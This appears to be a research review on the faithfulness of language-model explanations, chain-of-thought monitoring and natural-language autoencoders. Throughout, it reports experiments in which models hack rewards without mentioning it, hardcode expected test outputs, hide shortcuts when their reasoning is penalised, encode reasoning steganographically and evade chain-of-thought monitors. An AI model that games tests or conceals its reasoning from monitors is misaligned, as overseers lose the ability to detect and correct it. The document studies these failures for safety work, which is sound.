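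The researchers also mixed in more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more sycophantic, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. The models' explanations again changed to match their new behaviour. A developer could in principle use this to notice side effects of training without measuring new labels each time. Scores on general ability mostly fell by no more than about two points, although one of the two models tested lost about five points on school mathematics and nearly seven on a test of truthfulness.

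Rare behaviour is the hardest kind to train on with this method. If a model almost always behaves the same way, almost all its labels are the same, and it can learn to repeat that label without drawing on its internal computation. Qwen so rarely switched to refusing because of a description of the user that it never learned to predict this switch in its explanations. This limits the method's usefulness, since rare behaviour is often what developers most want to know about.

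### What this adds to the simplest-route argument

These results are the best evidence so far that true explanations can be the easiest to learn. In the hint task, the model can already answer the question, so it can use that ability to explain itself. Training led it to do so even when this didn't quite match the labels.

But the effect disappeared without the behavioural penalty, at a low learning rate and with small add-on matrices. Training can lead a model to reuse its own computation under some conditions, but researchers don't yet have a satisfactory account of them. Supervised fine-tuning also gave the model the form of the right explanation, which it would first have had to find by chance in reinforcement learning.

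The kind of errors in the labels also favoured a good result. Llama's different answers probably acted as noise in Qwen's training, since Qwen had no good way to predict them. In the diamond-vault problem, the wrong labels come from people, and language models are trained extensively to predict what people would say. Training that is robust to unpredictable errors might still teach a model predictable ones, so the Llama experiment offers little reassurance about explanations scored by human judges.

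### Rewarding an explanation for mentioning what mattered

In the experiments on hints, the researchers ask about a specific cue and the model fills in a template, but a user who asks "why did you say that?" doesn't name a cue. Cheah and colleagues come closer to this situation because their models write free-form explanations and are rewarded for mentioning the inserted text only when it mattered.

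Training a model to recognise what influenced an answer isn't enough to make it name that influence in its explanations. In one experiment, models were fine-tuned to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B became fairly good at this for single inserted words, but when the fine-tuned models had to explain an answer freely, they still failed to name the influences they could detect.

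Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between influence and mention for the free explanations over a whole dataset. They balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the original model's answer. If errors are equally common in both halves, the correlation is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of cases the explanation gets right. A correlation of 0 then means the explanations are no better than guessing, and 0.66 means they are right in about 83% of cases.

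| Inserted text | Model | Before training | After training | After training, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| A random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Somebody's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Somebody's opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The opinions were sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", always in favour of a wrong answer. The gains on familiar datasets are large. On new datasets, the scores for random words are close to zero, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. The gains for opinions do transfer, completely in Qwen's case. This may be because opinions come from a short list of templates, so the same rule about when to mention a teacher or a friend works on every dataset.

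They also tested whether training on one type of insertion helps with the other. Llama showed a small effect, with a correlation of 0.178, which they took as a sign that it had learned something general about disclosing influences. The effect did not replicate in Qwen. Even the Llama result is unclear. They write that training on random words helped with opinions, but their detailed results list the 0.178 under training on opinions and testing on random words, and show almost no gain in the other direction.

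### Checks for gaming the reward

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets a correlation of zero on balanced data, so neither strategy can explain the gains. Cheah and colleagues checked for two subtler strategies. The first is copying long stretches of the prompt to make sure the explanation mentions the right word, but explanations that correctly named an influence did not overlap with the prompt significantly more than before training. The second is writing less to avoid mentioning something by mistake. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. The researchers treat this as caution rather than cheating, but they recognise that it may remove context a reader needs.

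A harder problem is that the reward depends only on whether the explanation contains the word, not on how the explanation uses it. One question asked whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike, and added that a colleague had said the answer was C, "maybe". Qwen answered "no" without the colleague's remark and C with it. The trained model explained that the text gave no information about repairs, so nobody could be sure, and ended by saying that the colleague's answer was correct. This explanation got full marks because it mentioned the colleague, whose opinion had changed the answer. But it presents the colleague as merely agreeing with independent reasoning, so a reader would probably come away with a false belief about why the model answered C.

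Cheah and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the measurements. They computed the influence labels from the model before training and did not update them, so some of the gain may have come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations. They didn't measure this drift. Guo and colleagues did measure it in their own experiments, which makes the results from their smaller and more artificial task easier to interpret.

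### Other ways of giving the same explanation

If training improves a general ability to explain, the improvement should carry over to other forms of explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this on Tulu-2, an older family of open models, using classification tasks such as deciding whether a post is positive or negative.

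To make the training labels, they covered each word of the input in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's prediction:

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*)

Here *x* is the input, *ŷ* is the prediction and *w* is the covered word. The researchers used the word with the largest drop to build explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the model could name "hate" as the most important word, rewrite the sentence with "hate" blacked out, or change the sentence to "I love waking up early" to reverse the prediction. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the prediction.

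Training on these labels usually helped. On the sentiment task, the share of faithful explanations from the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 14% to 26% for naming words, from 11% to 20% for blacking them out, and from 30% to 60% for rewriting the sentence. Training the model on correct answers to the classification task did not have this effect, so the improvement didn't come from the model getting better at the task. One exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the same model became worse at rewriting.

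A model trained only to name the important word also became better at two other styles of explanation, blacking out words and rewriting sentences. This is hard to explain if training taught only a fixed form of words. On new tasks, however, Doi and colleagues found reliable gains only for naming words, and these were small, at 7 and 4 percentage points for the model trained on sentiment. When the models could use several words, naming was again the only style that improved consistently at every length.

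Both this study and that of Cheah and colleagues therefore found that models learned more than memorised templates, but neither found that this learning carried over to every context where someone asks for an explanation. Both studies used small models, and nobody has shown whether larger ones would generalise better.

### What a correct counterfactual answer leaves unsaid

Suppose a model correctly explains that its answer would change from A to B without the hint. It may have treated the hint as evidence, used it to break a tie, or simply copied the last letter in the prompt. The explanation is the same in all three cases, but each would lead us to expect different behaviour if, say, the hint came from an unreliable source.

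The explanation doesn't show that the model examined its earlier computation. The model could answer the question again while ignoring the hint, then report the result. This would still be a kind of privileged access, because no other model can do it as well, and it fits the evidence that answering and explaining share mechanisms. But reporting what it would have answered without the hint doesn't explain how the model arrives at its answers.

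Even correct answers can mislead when there is more than one cause. A prompt might contain both a hint and a teacher's opinion in favour of A, either of which alone would change the model's answer. Removing just one of them would then make no difference. If asked about each removal separately, the model would be correct to say that its answer would stay the same, but a reader might conclude that neither the hint nor the opinion had mattered. Something like this may be common in ordinary text. In the labels that Doi and colleagues made for the smaller Tulu-2 model, covering even the most influential word changed the prediction only about a third of the time.

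Questions about patching get closer to the mechanism because they concern particular layers and tokens. To answer one correctly, an explainer might have to predict that changing an activation would turn "France" into "Italy", but it doesn't have to explain what the activation represents. Feature descriptions cover what a feature responds to and leave out what the model does with it. Explaining how a hint led to an answer would require both kinds of information, but Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so no explainer had to combine them.

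## What happens when training pressure falls on written reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to produce that answer, whereas a confession comes too late to play any part. Each token the model writes becomes input for later ones, so a calculation too long for one pass through the layers can continue in the text. If a model can't do a long multiplication without intermediate results, a correct product suggests that those results are somewhere in its written reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that if an ability requires written steps and those steps are missing, the model is probably not using that ability, unless it has hidden them in text about something else.

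The same dependence exposes the text to the task reward, which reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares chain of thought to a network's internal representations, except that chain of thought is in natural language. Training shapes it to produce a high-scoring output, so it may not contain the information needed by a monitor, meaning a person or model that reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

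Chain of thought is therefore closely tied to a model's computation only when the model has to write out steps to do the task. A long plan might require this, but many shortcuts don't. For example, copying a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without mentioning the hint.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for faithful reasoning, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer:

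- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness*: for someone who has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A false account can meet all three requirements. Suppose a model takes the number 52 from a hint, invents some steps that lead to 52, and then reads its answer off those steps. The reasoning determines the answer, so *H*(*A* | *C*) is zero, and the reasoning is complete because *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) can never be larger than *H*(*A* | *C*). Editing the steps would change the answer too. But the reasoning never mentions the hint, so a reader would be wrong about where 52 came from. The requirements test whether the answer passes through the text, which is only part of what we want from an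 explanation. Jia and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint.

### When only the answer earns a reward

Models differ a lot in how often they mention a hint. Jia and colleagues gave difficult science questions to two open models that reason before answering, and kept the cases where adding a hint changed the answer. According to a panel of four judge models, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

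In one experiment, researchers rewarded Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a guess from a "Stanford professor", which was right three times out of four. Always copying the guess would score about 75%, and the model's accuracy ended up near that level. The model followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, while the share of its reasoning that contained the guessed number stayed low and unstable.

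The researchers also changed the guess in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the answer probabilities. If *K*ₚ is the effect of changing the prompt and *K*꜀ the effect of changing the reasoning, their measure is

(*K*꜀ − *K*ₚ) / (*K*꜀ + *K*ₚ)

which is 1 if only the reasoning matters and −1 if only the prompt does. It became increasingly negative during training. The model was learning to take its answer directly from the prompt, whatever the reasoning contained.

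A coding task produced a similar result. Gemma-3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of them, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%, because many of its programs just listed the expected outputs. The model almost never disclosed this in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues measured disclosure mainly by searching the reasoning for code of that kind, which could miss an admission in ordinary words, but they also used a judge model as a check.

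In both tasks the shortcut was available during training, so the results show a model learning a shortcut without mentioning it, rather than becoming less open about shortcuts in general. Better evidence for the general effect comes from a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics without hints. At several stages, Jia and colleagues inserted wrong hints into 1,000 problems the model had not trained on. Among the answers that followed the hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it fell as training went on. The reward never involved hints, so the model had no incentive to hide them. Part of the decline could be due to a change in which problems the model answered by following the hint, but the overall rate of following hints was about the same as in a second run, where mentions did not decline.

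These models are small, and the shortcuts they took need little or no written reasoning. The results still count against the idea that reasoning stays informative as long as nobody rewards or penalises its content.

Developers also put pressure on reasoning to save money. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning. A judge model then rated the text from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility. The researchers combined the ratings as

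√(coverage × legibility)

so a text that scored 4 for one and 1 for the other would get 2. After 200 training steps, the average had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These are modest losses. They came from a reward that had no preference about what the reasoning said, only about how long it took to say it.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

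Penalizing the content of reasoning is a more direct pressure, and Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect using an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

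Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

The last two figures are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. To convert them to counts, we can assume that the model made 100 hacks at the start and that the 26% is growth in the number of hacks.

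| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this rough estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore makes the loss of disclosure look larger than it was, perhaps because the model kept admitting hacks but in fewer words. Even at the end, it mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But someone who judged the training by the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen.

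Google compared this with a similar run in which the thoughts were hidden, presumably from whatever was applying the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It is less clear whether the penalty contributed to the increase in hacking, since Gemma's hacks increased in the code-repair task without any such penalty.

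The size of the effect may also be specific to Google's models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and a model with more control could presumably more easily avoid mentioning a penalised subject.

OpenAI had found the same pattern in a deliberate experiment, in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that reasoning about the bad behaviour disappeared but the behaviour did not. Schulz and colleagues add that the study didn't show that the model had been using the suppressed reasoning for computation. If it hadn't, it could have left the reasoning out without impairing the behaviour.

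Anwar and colleagues report an extreme case in a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on programming problems under pressure from a monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the model's hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of its other answers, so it was slightly less likely to flag a hack than an answer that wasn't one. The researchers picked this version of the model because it hid its failures so often. The result therefore shows how badly monitoring can fail under such pressure, not how badly it usually fails.

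### Accuracy and approval

Training can put pressure on written reasoning by penalising mentions of shortcuts or by rewarding accuracy. The penalty favours reasoning with content that somebody likes, whereas the accuracy reward favours reasoning that matches what the model did.

Suppose a model can take a shortcut that always earns the answer reward of 1, or do honest work that succeeds 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average. Three schemes could be used to train it. The first rewards only the answer. The second also subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The third rewards the answer and adds 0.5 whenever the reasoning is right about whether the model took a shortcut.

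| | Reasoning mentions taking a shortcut | Reasoning mentions no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut taken** | Answer only: 1.0<br>Penalty for mentions: 0.5<br>Bonus for accuracy: 1.5 | Answer only: 1.0<br>Penalty for mentions: 1.0<br>Bonus for accuracy: 1.0 |
| **No shortcut taken** | Answer only: 0.6<br>Penalty for mentions: 0.1<br>Bonus for accuracy: 0.6 | Answer only: 0.6<br>Penalty for mentions: 0.6<br>Bonus for accuracy: 1.1 |

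When training rewards only the answer, the model should take the shortcut, and mentioning it doesn't affect the reward. How often the model mentions the shortcut can then drift as a side effect of other changes, as seems to have happened in the Qwen run on mathematics. The penalty favours using the shortcut without mentioning it, while the bonus for accuracy favours disclosing it.

None of the three favours honest work. The bonus adds 0.5 both to honest work and to a shortcut the reasoning mentions, so the shortcut keeps its lead of 0.4. Removing that lead requires a penalty on the shortcut itself. If every shortcut lost 0.5, mentioned or not, both cells in the top row would fall to 0.5, and honest work would score highest, at 0.6.

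But a grader can penalise a shortcut only if it finds it. Suppose it always finds shortcuts that the reasoning mentions, and finds others with probability *d*. An unmentioned shortcut then earns 1 − 0.5*d* on average. This is more than the 0.5 for a mentioned shortcut if *d* is below 1, and more than the 0.6 for honest work if *d* is below 0.8. So if the grader can use the reasoning as evidence, penalising shortcuts also discourages mentioning them. This would explain Google's result even if nobody penalised the words themselves.

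Imperfect detection undermines the bonus for accuracy less. If the judge misses a shortcut the model didn't mention, the model gets a bonus it didn't earn, but admitting the shortcut still earns at least as much if the judge believes the admission. As with confessions about tampering, silence is the better choice only if the judge is more likely to misunderstand an admission than to notice the shortcut without one.

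Confession training keeps the bonus separate from the reward for the answer. This is harder with chain of thought because the same text also has to help solve the problem. Rewarding the reasoning for accuracy could make it more open but less useful, or encourage the model to add an admission unrelated to how it reaches the answer. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows, so they don't have to label shortcuts. This restored part of the monitor's ability to detect hacks in the model that hid them, so pressure on reasoning doesn't always make it less informative.

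### When the model needs to write the reasoning down

The table assumes that the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. If the model needs the written steps, it loses the reward for the answer when it leaves them out, so it can keep that reward and avoid the penalty only by reasoning in a form that the grader doesn't recognise. Skaf and colleagues found that penalties on the reasoning process can produce encoded reasoning of this kind, which the model still relies on for its answer. Schulz and colleagues found that reasoning inside innocuous text is much harder for models to learn than passing a message in it, although they did learn an easy version of such reasoning.

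For now, then, a penalty seems more likely to stop a model from mentioning a simple shortcut than to teach it to conceal a long plan. The difficulty of concealing a long plan is less reassuring about hidden codes in NLAs, because a verbalizer only has to pass information to the reconstructor, not calculate anything in the text it writes.

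## Changes to training meant to keep explanations truthful

Rewarding a verbalizer only for reconstruction doesn't encourage true claims, so one remedy is to reward those as well. This might lower reconstruction scores only slightly, since the NLA that started from false summaries in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* scored almost as well as the normal one.

### Rewarding claims that a program or a judge can check

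An independent researcher tried this in July 2026 with an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a judge model found that the input did not support about 90% of the specific claims. Ten judge models compared descriptions from before and after this training and preferred the later ones 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance.

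Deleting the false details would have been a poor fix, because the reconstructor was using them. When the researcher replaced the names, numbers and quotations in each description with others of the same kind, the FVE fell by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. In Anthropic's released NLAs, the same two changes lowered it by 0.394 and 0.103.

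This seems to conflict with Dingeto's audit, which found that reconstruction depended on only about 2% of specific claims. But Dingeto changed one claim at a time, and a group of names can convey a subject even if no single name matters much. The researcher's swaps also replaced any correct names, so false names can't account for all of the loss.

The researcher then added a term to the reward, equal to the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the term is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. The judges now preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time. The factual term clearly didn't ruin the reconstruction, though the FVE might have risen further in 800 steps of ordinary training.

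The check only matches exact strings. A description gets full credit for naming someone in the text even if it is wrong about what that person did, and no credit for writing "seventeen" where the text has "17". The verbalizer could also raise its share of matches by including only the few names and numbers most likely to match. Even after the extra training, most names and numbers in the descriptions did not appear in the text.

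Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can assess whole claims. They gave it the passage and four sampled continuations, and it scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. They then added *β*(*s* − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, where *s* is the score, so a score of 5 left the reward unchanged. They chose *β* so that the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

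Using the judge throughout training led to descriptions that contained fewer false claims but were vague. For a list of music genres, the ordinary NLA wrote of a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the one trained with the judge wrote of a "music listing involving release or artist context". The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for empty statements but penalised false details heavily, so vagueness was probably still the safer choice.

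Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained for 500 iterations without the judge, then for another 50 with it. The extra training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, and a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear loss was that when researchers added a concept to the model's activations as a test, the descriptions mentioned it less often than before the extra training.

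The factual reward may have caused this loss directly. The added concept is in the activation but not in the passage, so a verbalizer that reports it correctly makes a claim that the passage doesn't support. If training discourages unsupported claims, it should make such reports less common. The string check has the same problem with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so the check would treat a correct report of the intermediate step as an error. Bazzani and Mossing's instructions are more lenient. They neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so a false claim about its reasoning gets the same reward as a true one.

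### Information that squared error doesn't reward

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reduce confabulation and bad writing. It changes the measure of the reconstructor's success to reward information that the usual squared error misses. They decided against using the source text in the reward because that would bias explanations away from what a verbalizer can learn from the activation alone.

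To see what squared error misses, suppose that the activation *h* and the reconstructor's guess *u* both have length 1, as in the standard method. Then

‖*h* − *u*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*u*‖² − 2*h*·*u* = 2 − 2*h*·*u*

Many activations may fit the same description. If *μ* is their average, the expected error of a guess *u* is 2 − 2*μ*·*u*. The best guess points along *μ*, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖*μ*‖. The best possible score therefore depends only on this average, not on how the activations are spread around it.

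Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their average is zero, so without a description the lowest expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the lowest expected error is still 2. If the reconstructor outputs (1, 0), its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The description therefore gets no reward, even though it halves the number of possibilities.

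Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

*x* = *ah* + *bε*

where *ε* is random noise, and *a* and *b* set the mixture, with *a*² + *b*² = 1. In the example, suppose the true activation points right, *b*/*a* is 0.6, and the noisy copy, divided by *a*, is at (0.55, 0.5). This point is almost as close to up as to right. Without the description, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the word "horizontal", the reconstructor can dismiss up and down, so its best estimate is about (0.91, 0) and its error is less than 0.01.

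The size of this benefit depends on the amount of noise. If the copy is nearly clean, the reconstructor can recover the activation whatever the description says. If it is almost pure noise, only the average matters, as before. Lek and colleagues therefore add up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

*R* = −½ ∫ E‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖² d*λ*

Here *ε̂* is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and *λ* = log(*a*²/*b*²) runs from −8 (mostly noise) to 8 (mostly signal). Apart from a term that is the same for every description of an activation, *R* is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to the real activation. In the example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, or 0.69 nats. This equals one bit, the information in a description that halves the possibilities.

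Flow-NLAs were trained for the same three open models as the standard NLAs. In the table, the number before each arrow is for standard training and the number after it is for Flow-NLA.

| Model | Questions about the source that a judge answers correctly from the explanation | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% → 80.3% | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
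| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% → 78.4% | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The explanations stayed about as useful, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the verbalizer learning less. In another test, a judge used the explanations to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The judge's score fell by two points for Qwen and four for Apertus, but rose by about two for Gemma.

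Flow-NLA mostly prevented the deterioration that standard training causes. Late in training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was near or below its level after the warm start, although most claims still failed the check.

It is also unclear why the new reward helps reduce false claims. The four-direction example shows that squared error can ignore useful information, but it doesn't show that rewarding this information should discourage invented names. Lek and colleagues treat whether it does as an empirical question and warn that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. Other differences in the training may also have contributed to the improvement. The reconstructor had a different warm start, and the new method scored explanations using a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights, while the standard method uses the current weights.

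Flow-NLA is also harder to train. The reconstructor has to make predictions at several noise levels to score one description and adapt as the verbalizer's use of language changes. An earlier version of the reward compared the real activation with samples generated by the reconstructor. As the average reconstruction improved, those samples became too similar to each other, so Lek and colleagues abandoned that version.

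### Rewriting the text during training

A verbalizer could still encode information in its choice of words even if training rewarded facts or used a better measure of reconstruction. The online critic who imagined an adjective with a secret meaning proposed having one or more unrelated models paraphrase each explanation during training, and showing the reconstructor only the paraphrase. If a signal in the choice between "big" and "large" doesn't survive the paraphrase, it can't improve the reconstruction, so training wouldn't reward it. The paraphraser should not be another Claude model, because it might share the odd association and preserve the signal.

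Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased and shuffled explanations only after training, as a test. In an online discussion, Kantamneni wrote that adding such changes to the training loop as a preventative measure "seems reasonable to explore". Nobody appears to have published results from an NLA trained this way, so its benefit and any loss in reconstruction accuracy are unknown. The loss might be smaller than the one Dingeto measured when paraphrasing finished explanations, because the reconstructor would also train on paraphrases. The critic expected the extra computation to be small compared with that of reinforcement learning on two language models.

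One drawback of training on paraphrases is that paraphrasing would become less useful as a test, because an NLA trained this way should pass it even if it hides information in some other way. The critic acknowledged this but thought a model was unlikely to find a hidden meaning that every paraphraser would preserve. Dingeto's artificial stories give some reason to doubt that, since a code that uses "market" to mean a forest would probably survive a good paraphrase.

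An earlier proposal, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, might do better against this kind of code. In it, an agent writes notes about its internal state and then has to work from them. The proposal includes a paraphraser, called a Synonymizer, but adds a second agent with different training data and a different starting point. Both agents should use ordinary words in roughly the same way, but they will probably hide information differently. Training would therefore penalise any passage in an agent's notes that either the other agent or an earlier version of the same agent would have been unlikely to write. For example, if only one agent uses "market" to mean a forest, the penalty should discourage that use.

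According to the proposal, this might suppress a code without removing the mechanism behind it, so the code could return quickly when ordinary training resumed. The proposal suggests that doing both kinds of training at once may be better. It includes no experimental results, and two copies of the same language model might hide information in similar ways.

### Training the model that is being explained

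An explanation can also be false because the activation doesn't contain the fact, or contains it in a form the verbalizer can't easily use. After two more obvious fixes had failed, Dingeto's method, RECAP, dealt with this by changing the model being explained.

One change rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose, but the share of specific claims that the reconstruction depended on barely changed, going from 2.1% to 2.5% with one training method and to 2.0% with another. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Even a real improvement might not have made the text truer, because the reconstruction also depends on private codes.

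The other change was to train the target model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. A reconstruction lacks whatever the explanation failed to convey, so an activation that becomes more like its reconstruction loses those details too. Dingeto found this loss at every strength tested, although the model predicted text as well as before. Newly fitted probes could not recover the details, so the information had not just moved to a different part of the activation.

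Checking the model with a fixed probe doesn't solve the problem either, because training changes the model's representations. Within 1,500 further training steps, Dingeto's probes performed near chance. The information was still there, and the probes worked again after a simple linear conversion between the old and new activations.

RECAP adds small linear predictors to the target model and trains them together with it. Training minimises

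*L*(*θ*) + *w L*′(*h*(*θ*), *y*; *φ*)

where *θ* stands for the target's weights and *φ* for those of the predictors. *L* is the ordinary loss for predicting text. *L*′ is high when the predictors can't read the chosen facts *y* from the activation *h*, and *w* sets how much this matters. The facts come from a record of the input, such as where a story takes place, so the model can't satisfy the predictors by discarding details. It could adapt to these particular predictors, however, so Dingeto tested it with new probes that had played no part in the training.

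On the artificial stories and marketplace scenes, the new probes recovered all the chosen facts in all five runs. The loss for predicting text rose by 0.001 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. Newly trained NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the reconstruction depended on those facts. No private codes appeared, and the explanations scored almost as highly with an independent reconstructor as with the trained one.

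Mia's story puts her in a forest with a compass, but the standard NLA had described a market and a mirror. With RECAP, the explanation included the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.3. But it also had her finding an acorn instead of the story's bead, a detail that the activation couldn't contain. In a sample of 400 stories, RECAP reduced false claims about the name, place and object from 733 out of 1,200 to zero. False claims about the activity and ending barely changed, from 698 to 706 out of 800. RECAP makes chosen facts easier to report, but it doesn't train the verbalizer to leave out details that the activation can't contain.

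The results were weaker on ordinary text, with Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 content words and trained the model to keep a record of which ones had occurred recently. A new probe could tell a passage with one of these words from a passage without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. RECAP raised the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, too small an increase to distinguish from zero.

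The verbalizer used this only partially. Of the words it listed, 44% to 46% were in the passage, compared with 6% without RECAP, but it mentioned only 29% of the words that were there. At least 33% of the listed words were false but still affected the reconstruction, compared with at least 42% without RECAP.

The activation contained the missing facts. When a probe identified as many of the passage's words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of its answers were correct. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between the verbalizer and the probe. A fact that a simple probe can read may still be hard for a verbalizer to express, so the probe is the safer source for the chosen facts.

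RECAP hurts next-token prediction more when developers want many facts. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 13% to 18% less probability. The training target also matters. In one version with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by always answering that a word was absent, and new probes could recover nothing. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the rare cases in which a word was present.

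When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the predictors' loss at every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which facts they will want to check, then keep training the model to retain them.

### Truth about the text and truth about the computation

These changes make different things matter to training, but none of them directly rewards a true account of how the model reached its answer.

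| Change | What training favours | Does it depend on truth about the input? | Does it depend on truth about the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Names and numbers found in the source | Yes, for exact matches | No |
| Bazzani and Mossing's judge | Claims that fit the passage or its continuations | Yes | Only indirectly, through predictions of what comes next |
| Flow-NLA | Text that helps to recover the activation from noise | No | No |
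| Paraphrasing | Information that survives rewording | No | No |
| RECAP | Activations from which a probe can read chosen facts | Yes, but only in training the target model | No |

In Denamganaï's example, "Texas" and "Ohio" are swapped in the explanations. Flow-NLA's reward would stay the same if the reconstructor reversed the swap before decoding, and a paraphraser would normally preserve either name. A factual check, however, would detect the swap if the source mentioned one of the states. The source for the Dallas question mentions neither, so the check can't show which state the model used in its reasoning.

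The sampled continuations come closest to testing the model, assuming the target model wrote them. If the description says the model predicts "Austin", and the continuations contain "Austin", the description is right about what the model will write. But the model would produce the same continuations if it had memorised the answer without working out the state.

RECAP changes the model's activations, but the model may not use the facts it has learned to keep there. When Dingeto altered the activations at the chosen layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. An explanation could therefore correctly report a fact that is in the activations but has almost no effect on the answer.

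To reward explanations for describing the computation truthfully, researchers would need to measure what happens when they change the input or the activations, as they did to train explanations of hints and patches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a verbalizer on several tasks together, including reconstruction and predicting the results of patching experiments. Part of the reward would then depend on the effects of the model's activations. It would still be unclear whether accuracy on the measured questions also makes the verbalizer's free descriptions more accurate.
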